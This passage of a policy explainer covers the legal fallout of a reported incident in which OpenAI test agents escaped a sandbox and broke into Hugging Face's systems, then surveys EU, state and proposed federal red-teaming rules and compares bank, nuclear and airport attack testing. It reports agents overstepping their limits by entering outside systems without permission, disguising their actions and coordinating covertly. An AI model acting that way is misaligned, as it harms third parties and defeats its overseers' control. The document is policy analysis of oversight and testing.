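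OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of the wording and redactions. For the worst incidents, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation. It wants them to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, neither of which it could do at OpenAI.

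### Who could be liable

A victim would normally seek compensation first from the developer, which chose to test a dangerous model and was responsible for containing it. If a contractor ran the test, the victim might have a claim against both. If a contractor's test does $5 million of damage to a hospital and the hospital's insurer pays $4 million, the hospital bears the rest. The insurer can then usually try to recover its money from whoever was at fault.

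The developer might blame the contractor for leaving the sandbox connected to the internet, and the contractor might blame the developer for supplying a model without safeguards. Their contract might limit the contractor's liability to its fee of, say, $300,000. That limit would affect how the two companies shared the bill, but it would not bind the hospital or its insurer, because neither signed the contract. If the contractor could not pay, the hospital and its insurer would have to rely on their claim against the developer.

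If the insurer paid and nobody sued, the developer would bear none of the damage, and other hospitals might pay for it through higher premiums.

Criminal law fits these cases badly because laws against computer intrusion generally apply to people who act intentionally, and OpenAI says no human directed the attack. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

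### California's lawsuit and the federal inquiry

State officials have been less forgiving. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, as Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports.

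California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and allowing agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also calls the testing a public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The remedies it seeks include court orders, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

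The penalties could be small. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each and held both named OpenAI companies responsible, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently, such as one per person OpenAI misled, and reach a far larger total. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the penalties would.

Much of the case depends on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls it "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and had missed or ignored signs that they were escaping. OpenAI can reply that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents found flaws nobody knew about. This is a fair answer to the charge that OpenAI should have predicted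 the agents' route, but it is weaker on whether OpenAI should have expected some kind of escape, since its staff had seen an agent reach the internet in May.

The nuisance claim looks harder to prove. The known damage in July fell mainly on one company, so the state relies heavily on the danger to other internet users. The state also cites other incidents, including access to non-public data from Australian government websites in June. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of these cases public. These cases were not necessarily all successful attacks.

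OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also reports him saying that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports. The argument that the whole industry shares the problem could hurt OpenAI as well as help it, because a widely known problem is easier to foresee. Several of the most damaging facts, including the decision of 27 June, appear in OpenAI's own report, so other companies may conclude that it is safer to publish less. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce that temptation.

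The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, while Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the state. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is conducting a broader inquiry. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September and that it covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to other press reports, it began before OpenAI disclosed the July attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

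### Rules for government testers

Commercial pressure cannot explain every failure of this kind. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no product to launch, has published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its own cyber tests. METR cites the report as evidence that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. Like AI companies, the institute had to contain agents whose abilities it was trying to discover.

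An external mandate that handed these tests to a government body or an independent firm would therefore not make them safe for outsiders. It would also need to set rules for whoever runs them. The tester should have written permission from the owner of every system the agents may attack, and should check beforehand that the exercises can be solved. One named person should watch the test, with the power and the duty to stop it if an agent leaves the agreed scope. The tester also needs enough money or insurance to compensate victims, and a deadline for telling them what happened, since Hugging Face spent days investigating an attacker that OpenAI could have identified.

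If a government institute runs the test, suing it can be harder than suing a company. An institute that investigated its own accident would also be in much the same position as OpenAI was in July. Someone outside the institute should have the power to investigate without being invited.

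## What the law requires and what bills would add

Among the European and American laws in force in December 2026, only the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them adversarially. American state laws mostly require companies to publish how they manage severe risks, and Illinois will add a yearly audit in 2028. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law as of 2 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

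A rule can compel a company to test its models, disclose the results, submit to an independent audit, or use a government-licensed auditor. These duties have different effects. Suppose a company gives its red team two days with a new model, which is too short for proper testing, and the team finds nothing. If the company truthfully publishes this, it has met a duty to disclose. It may also pass an audit that only compares its conduct with its own policy, as long as the policy promised no more than two days. Only a standard for the testing, or an auditor empowered to judge its quality, would expose the problem.

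### The revoked executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The companies had to report how their models performed in red-team tests based on guidance that NIST would write. Until that guidance existed, they had to hand over "the results of any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

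The word "any" left a large gap, because a company that had not tested its model for biological weapons risks had no results to report. The order also did not stop a company from releasing a model after a bad result. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule for regular reporting, and Congress has not put a similar duty into law.

### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

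The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to identify and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

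Article 55 therefore requires adversarial testing but lets a company use employees, contractors or software to do it. The Act doesn't specify how many people must do the work, whom they report to or whether they can delay a launch.

A Code of Practice published in July 2025 adds some detail. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with Article 55, while others must show this in another adequate way. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out. Its safety chapter calls for testers to try as hard as a realistic attacker would, and to attack the safeguards as well as measure what the model can do. The chapter gives at least 20 working days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

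The Code also requires independent external evaluators to test the model in addition to the company's own staff, with two exceptions. A company can skip external testing if the model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It can also do so if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The first exception could cover many routine updates, and the company itself makes the initial safety comparison.

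The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

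### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

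When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 neither requires a company to have a red team nor sets a standard for a red team's work. A company must carry out the adversarial testing it promises in its framework, so it has to do little if it promises little.

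New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature dropped this ban when they amended the law to resemble California's, so it, too, is mainly a disclosure law.

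Illinois went further with SB 315. According to Broadband Breakfast, it was the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, of whether developers comply with its frontier AI safeguards. Such an audit could establish whether a company did the red teaming it had promised, but not necessarily whether the work was done well.

Two California bills dealt with the auditors. SB 813, as first drafted, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish a list of them and take complaints about misconduct. Enrolment makes auditors easier to trace, but it is a much weaker test of competence than a licence. Neither bill appears to have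 passed, since Broadband Breakfast's November summary of California's frontier AI law lists only SB 53.

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that a president cannot abolish state laws. The order does not excuse developers from complying with SB 53 while any court challenge is pending.

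### Where the FRONTIER Act came from

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which covered subjects ranging from classroom teaching to catastrophic risk. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it might have had to go through eight committees as a single bill, so its sponsors split it up. They introduced the rules for frontier developers on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

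The June draft would have required every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It also protected whistleblowers, and its audit requirements and limits on state law would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The later FRONTIER Act requires licensed auditors only for the very largest companies and has no whistleblower section or expiry date. Critics still sometimes attack it for a three-year freeze on state law that was in the June draft, not the Act.

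### Who would have to do what

The bill has three levels of coverage, and a company at one level also has the duties of any level below it. The bill counts a company's revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of its affiliates.

| Level | Which developers | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
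| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development | Publish and follow a risk framework; register with the Commerce Department; commission an annual audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

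The annual audit resembles the one in Illinois. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework, and needs relevant experience but no licence. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not tie the auditor's pay to the result.

A very large developer would also need an "independent verification organization" to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. The FRONTIER Act defines the standard as risk mitigation "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier must consider the likelihood and size of both the benefits and the harms.

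Suppose a model is expected to bring $30 billion in benefits but has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the model comfortably meets the standard. On a literal reading, it would still do so if the company had refused to buy a $10 million filter that would halve the risk. The verifier could recommend the filter, but the definition does not require a company to take every cheap precaution. The bill also contains no method for estimating the probabilities, so each verifier would have to propose its own.

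The verifier would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so managers could not soften it first. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it would correct any failings, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the plan was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to send the government a response that included the verifier's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

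Red teaming appears only once in the bill, in the clause about state law. The bill does not require a company to have a red team or to attack its models. But a developer's framework must describe how the developer assesses whether each model has a dangerous capability. A verifier could ask for unredacted records and interview staff, so it could find out how long the red team had worked and what the team had found, and could recommend that the company do more. A company that refused the verifier access would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

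### How the government would license verifiers

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, who would do the work and how it would check that a company had corrected its failings. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

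A verifier could lose its licence if it failed to follow its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. It could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to act. This exception would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems. But each company would choose its own verifier, so verifiers might avoid becoming known as the strictest for fear of losing customers.

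The bill leaves most of the rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. Those rules could determine whether METR qualifies, since it accepts free use of developers' models. Fathom, a non-profit that developed the idea of independent verification and welcomed the bill, takes no donations from companies. Congress's auditors would report every year on the number of verifiers and how independent they seemed.

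The bill would also limit lawsuits against verifiers. If an approved model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A careless verifier could lose its licence but would not be liable to the victims.

None of this would happen quickly. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of August. If the Commerce Department then licensed the first verifier in December, the largest developers would have until December 2028 to hire one.

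The Secretary of Commerce could act faster in an emergency. If a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days based on a preliminary judgement. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it based on new findings. A company that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

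### What would happen to state law

The bill would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. It expressly includes the results and methods of red teaming in that disclosure. States could still apply general laws to AI companies, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

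It is unclear whether "new" refers to laws that states pass after the bill takes effect, which would leave SB 53 unaffected, or to any duty that federal law does not already impose. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office supports the second reading, because it names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause is aimed at. A court might give more weight to the bill's wording than to a sponsor's summary.

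Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she published an outline under which federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her outline would also extend independent verification and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. She had not published the full text by the end of November.

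*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The roundup adds that her version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The FRONTIER Act has not reached a vote in the House. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will have to start again.

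OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, backed the audits at a meeting with members of Congress. This was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work. OpenAI and Anthropic had helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, so a federal version would be largely familiar to them.

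Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, has outlined a much stricter proposal, a National AI Charter Act. It would require AI companies to hold a federal charter and renew it every ten years, and high-risk systems to undergo tests in isolated government facilities before release. The FRONTIER Act would instead leave testing to the companies and have a licensed verifier oversee the largest of them.

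### Reporting incidents

The laws set deadlines for telling the authorities about safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or its escape from its developer's control, but generally set none for reporting a red team's findings.

Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act's usual deadline is 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice allows two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

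OpenAI could argue that SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident did not require it to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Under the law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack physically hurt no one. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. Some of OpenAI's agents did disguise their actions, but California would have to show that this revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

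The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control as a reportable incident, even if it caused no injury. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. If agents reaching the internet without permission counts as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report what one of its teams saw in late May, more than a month before the attack. However, the report would have gone to the Commerce Department, and the bill would not require anyone to warn the victim.

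A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. It would therefore probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test and was carried out mostly by an unreleased model.

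It makes sense to exempt some tests from reporting, because a red team's job is to make a model misbehave in a sealed environment, and a duty to report every success would overwhelm officials. The exemption should end when a test affects anyone outside that environment. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this, since it exempts deception that a test was designed to provoke but does not exempt a loss of control.

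### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 protects red team members more than most other employees. Its whistleblower protections cover staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which describes much of a red team's work. A developer may not punish them for disclosing a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

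But SB 53 protects disclosures only to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so an OpenAI tester who told METR that managers had ignored a dangerous finding would have to rely on other laws or on the company's own rules for protection. SB 53 also refers to employees, which leaves independent experts and contractors' staff in a weaker position.

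European law is broader in this respect. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to violations of the AI Act, and it can protect self-employed people and contractors' workers as well as employees. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own. If the FRONTIER Act passed in its July form, SB 53's whistleblower protection would probably survive, because the federal bill blocks state rules about what developers must disclose but not rules about employees' disclosures.

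### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord and the FRONTIER Act both involve outside auditors, but they differ when a company and its auditor disagree. The bill would require auditors to be independent and the largest companies' verifiers to be licensed, and a company that refused access could face daily penalties. A company that dismissed its auditor under the accord would risk only criticism from the president and the press.

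| Measure | What it compels | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Disclosure of red-team results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adversarial testing, with documentation | In force; the Commission can impose fines |
| SB 53 (California) | Disclosure | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Disclosure | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
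| SB 315 (Illinois) | Independent audit | Audits begin in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure, independent audit and licensed verifiers | Not passed; Trahan is revising it |
| White House accord | Nothing; companies promise controls and an external auditor | Signed in September 2026 |

### A finding one week before launch

Suppose a developer is large enough to be covered by all of these rules. One week before it plans to release a model, its red team discovers a jailbreak that makes the model correct a novice's mistakes in growing a dangerous virus. Nobody outside the company has used the jailbreak, and engineers think a reliable fix would take a month.

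Biden's order listed biological weapons, so the company would have had to report the result to the government, but it could still have launched on time. The company has had no such duty since the order was revoked.

In the EU, the company would have to document the finding and reduce the risk. If it had signed the Code of Practice, it could launch only after deciding that the remaining risk was acceptable under criteria it had set in advance. It would also have to give the Commission a report on the model by launch day, although it could send an interim version and complete it within 15 working days. The Commission might therefore learn of the jailbreak only when the model was already on sale. It could then fine the company and order it to restrict or withdraw the model. The company could also launch outside the EU first and finish the fix before releasing the model in Europe.

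In California, whether the company could launch would depend largely on its own framework. If it had promised not to release a model with such a weakness, launching on Monday would break the law and could cost it $1 million. If the framework left the decision to executives, they could approve the launch and publish a summary of the risk assessment the same day, leaving out details that would help an attacker. They would not have to report the jailbreak as an incident, because nobody has been hurt. A tester who thought the launch endangered the public would have legal protection in going to the attorney general.

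New York's law would apply only from January, with much the same effect as California's. In Illinois, from 2028, an auditor might discover months later that the company had broken its own rules.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would again have to follow its framework and publish the results of its risk assessment at launch. It would not have to tell its verifier about the finding beforehand, since the bill gives verifiers access "upon request". Even if the verifier heard about the jailbreak that Monday and concluded that its earlier approval no longer held, it would have seven days to write a supplemental report and the company would then have another seven to reply, so the launch could easily come first. If the verifier thought catastrophe was imminent, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the release before the following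 Monday.

The accord would leave the company free to launch. The company's board committee might object if the executives chose to tell it about the jailbreak in time.

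## What compulsory attack testing did in other industries

Governments already require simulated attacks on European banks and US nuclear plants, and federal testers try to smuggle weapons through US airports. US law has also long required listed companies to have their accounts audited. These audits do not involve attacks, but they show what can happen when a company pays for its own inspection.

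| Check | Who sets the scope | Who chooses and pays the testers | Who sees the results | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European banks | The bank, with a public authority's approval | The bank, though the authority can reject its choice | The bank and the authority | The bank submits a plan to fix every finding |
| US nuclear plants | The regulator, until 2028 | The industry's trade association, in 2004 | The plant and the regulator; Congress gets a classified report and the public gets totals | The plant must correct serious defects |
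| US airports before September 2001 | The aviation regulator | The regulator, using its own staff | The regulator's managers | Very little, according to the testers |
| US airports since then | A government inspector general | The inspector general | Officials and Congress; the press through leaks | The government retrains screeners |
| Company audits since 2002 | Law and auditing standards | Independent directors choose, and the company pays | Investors see the auditor's opinion | The company corrects its accounts or risks a bad opinion |

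### Twelve weeks inside a bank

In threat-led penetration testing, hackers working for a bank imitate the criminals or foreign agents most likely to attack it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required important financial firms to run such tests since January 2025. Article 26, reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, requires a test of the firm's live systems at least every three years, though the authorities can ask a firm to test more or less often.

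*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (European Commission, 2025) sets out the testing procedure, which follows TIBER-EU, a voluntary framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018. The rules cover banks whose collapse would endanger the financial system, payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and the largest exchanges and insurers. An authority can excuse a firm whose risks do not justify a test.

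Only the bank's management body and a small control team know about the test, so the ordinary defenders get no warning. The control team proposes which critical functions, such as making payments, the testers should attack, and both the management body and the authority have to approve the list. An outside intelligence firm then spends about four weeks studying who might attack the bank and how. The bank picks at least three of the firm's scenarios, and only one of those may be speculative. The authority approves the intelligence report and the testers' plan.

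In a scenario about false payments, the testers might find an employee's details on social media, trick her into revealing a password and work their way from her computer to the payment system. If one defence stops them, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can still test the others. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, whereas the AI exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed generally lasted no more than two weeks.

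The testers report within four weeks of the end of the attack. Within ten weeks, the defenders write their own report and the two sides replay the attack together. Once the authority has accepted both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a remediation plan. For each finding, the plan must give the root cause, the proposed fix, the staff responsible and the risk of leaving the weakness unfixed.

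The authority then issues an attestation confirming that the bank carried out the test properly. A bank can receive one even if the testers reached every target. The European Commission describes the test as a learning experience and strongly encourages authorities not to let the officials who manage a test supervise the same bank during the test. This separation gives the bank less reason to hide weaknesses from those officials.

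The bank hires and pays outside testers, but it must first show the authority that they are qualified. The team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two other testers with at least two years each. The testers must also supply five references and carry insurance against their own negligence. A bank may use its own employees if the authority agrees, but it must use external testers for at least every third test. DORA requires the largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, to use external testers every time. Even when a bank's own employees run the test, an outside intelligence firm draws up the list of threats.

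DORA is too new to have produced much published evidence, but Britain has run a similar programme, called CBEST, since 2014. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* summarises 13 tests. Testers exploited passwords that staff kept in spreadsheets and shared folders, computers without the latest security updates, and helpdesks that barely checked who was asking for help. The Bank counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* points out that firms had left systems unpatched even though information about the flaws was public.

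The firms had also rated their own use of intelligence about attackers, and their scores exceeded their targets in every area. These scores are compatible with the test results, since a bank can be good at studying hackers and still leave a password in a spreadsheet. But the self-assessment alone would have been much more reassuring.

These weaknesses had come up before. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) "again" stressed basic security. The repetition suggests that fixing the faults at one bank does little for the next. It does not prove that the tests fail, because different firms may have taken part each year and the Bank does not publish what became of each finding. In 2025 the Bank urged firms to look for the underlying causes of their weaknesses, and to check that a fix had reduced the risk instead of just recording that it was installed.

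An AI regulator could copy much of this, including approval of the scope, a minimum length for the attack and a remediation plan for each finding. The tests also have no pass mark, which shows that a government can compel testing before anyone agrees on what counts as safe enough.

The comparison with bank testing is weaker when it comes to what to attack. A bank can list its critical functions, and it is clear whether the testers reached the payment system. A general-purpose model has open-ended uses. It might write software, advise a patient and answer a question about a virus, and experts can disagree about whether an answer about the virus would help anyone make a weapon. Bank testing would transfer more easily to an AI company's own security, where copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or getting an agent out of its sandbox is as clear a target as reaching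 a payment system.

Timing is also a problem, because a developer could release several newer models before the process ends. It takes about 60 weeks, not counting the time the authority needs for its approvals: six months to settle the scope, four weeks of intelligence work, 12 weeks of attacks, ten weeks for reports and the replay, and eight weeks for the remediation plan.

### Guards and attackers from the same company

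The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has staged mock attacks on power plants since 1982. In a "force-on-force" exercise, mock attackers try to reach and pretend to destroy enough safety equipment that a real attack would damage the reactor core or spent fuel pool. Guards with simulated weapons try to stop them, while other guards continue to protect the plant. The NRC decides what kind of attack a plant must be able to defeat, which is called the "design basis threat". According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, it describes the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics.

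The nuclear industry used to supply the mock attackers for the NRC's security exercises, and some were guards at the plant they attacked. The NRC suspended the exercises after the attacks of September 2001. When it tried out a more demanding version, it found that the mock attackers did not always fight like a well-trained force, so it looked for a better team.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) describes how the NRC chose an attack team. NRC staff considered employing about 40 attackers themselves but thought they could not recruit them in time. The Department of Energy had offered in writing to provide a team, but the staff left the offer out of their paper to the commissioners. Industry representatives disliked the idea of a single permanent team because it might become so skilled that it exceeded the design basis threat. In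 December 2003 the commissioners nevertheless voted for such a team, which the industry would recruit and the NRC would hold to its own standards.

In June 2004 the industry's trade association gave the contract to Wackenhut, a security company that guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. The Project On Government Oversight, a campaign group, had expected the NRC to create its own team, and wrote to the NRC's chairman that the award was "a blatant conflict of interest". Wackenhut had a reason to go easy on its own guards, since a bad result might lose it a customer, and to attack its competitors' guards harder.

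Wackenhut and the trade association responded with three promises. The head of the attack team would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive instead of to the manager of its guards. The team would recruit from other security companies, which eventually supplied about a third of its members. Members would not attack the plants where they normally worked. The NRC also kept control of the exercise, as its *Fact Sheet on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* emphasised. It chose the targets, approved the plans of attack, had contractors follow the attackers and judged the result.

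Congress wrote the exercises into law in August 2005. Under the provision in the U.S. Code (2014), the NRC must evaluate security at least every three years at the plants it selects, make those plants correct serious defects and report to Congress every year. It must also reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the results, but only as it "determines to be necessary and appropriate", and Congress did not forbid one company from supplying both sides of an exercise.

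Nine months later, the inspector general reported that the three promises were still voluntary and that the NRC had no power to enforce them. Nobody could guarantee that Wackenhut's two divisions did not share information, and the manager who was supposed to keep the attackers separate had since moved to another job in the company. Separately, an official at one plant had tried to find out the date of its exercise early, and an employee on loan to the trade association may have passed it on. But the inspector general's staff watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign of cheating, and there is no evidence that the conflict of interest changed a result.

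Plants now do well in these exercises. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* counts 33 exercises in 2025, including some at a nuclear fuel factory. The defence was effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. Since 2018, it has been ineffective in no more than two exercises in any year. Active-duty members of the US special forces helped design the 2025 attacks. The NRC withholds the details of each exercise because they would help a real attacker. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the success comes from strong guards and how much from attacks that are too easy.

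In April 2026 the commissioners voted that the NRC would stop running the exercises itself after 2028. Their staff had recommended keeping two exercises per inspection and giving plants a larger role in planning them. The commissioners went further and decided that the plant would run a single exercise while the NRC observed, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) estimates that, under the wider changes, security inspections will take about half the resources they previously needed.

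Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the new programme is unlikely to meet the law's requirement to reduce conflicts of interest. Gardner (2026), in *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants*, reports the NRC's reply that it is moving from a pass/fail test to training, so conflict-of-interest concerns "are significantly reduced". Plants do have less reason to cheat when nobody is grading them, but Congress wanted the exercises to assess whether guards could defend the plant, and training does that less well. The statute has not changed since 2005, so the regulator is choosing to turn a government test back into a largely internal one.

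The closest parallel in AI is an evaluator that also sells the developer's products or services, as Accenture does for Anthropic. The nuclear case suggests that a regulator can limit the damage by choosing the targets and judging the results itself, even if the attackers come from the industry. It also suggests that rules on independence should be enforceable from the start.

AI, however, has no design basis threat. A regulator could invent one, such as a biology graduate with a month to spare and $10,000 of equipment, and give developers a definite test by requiring that a model's safeguards stop this person. But a nuclear plant has known equipment to protect from a limited group of attackers, while millions of people can use a model for purposes the regulator never imagined. A model's safeguards could stop the graduate and still let it help an experienced fraudster. The worry about an attack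 team becoming too good also makes less sense for AI, since a jailbreak that one expert discovers can soon be available to everyone.

### Warnings at the airport

The US Federal Aviation Administration created its red team after a bomb destroyed a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie in 1988. The team's members were federal employees, so they had no customer to please. They tried to get weapons and imitation bombs past airport screeners, who at the time worked for the airlines or their contractors.

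Bogdan Dzakovic, one of the team's leaders, told the 9/11 Commission in May 2003 that they had beaten airport security up to 90 per cent of the time. He said managers had ordered the team not to write up some results and not to retest airports where it had found especially serious problems. He said the agency later began warning airports before the supposedly secret tests.

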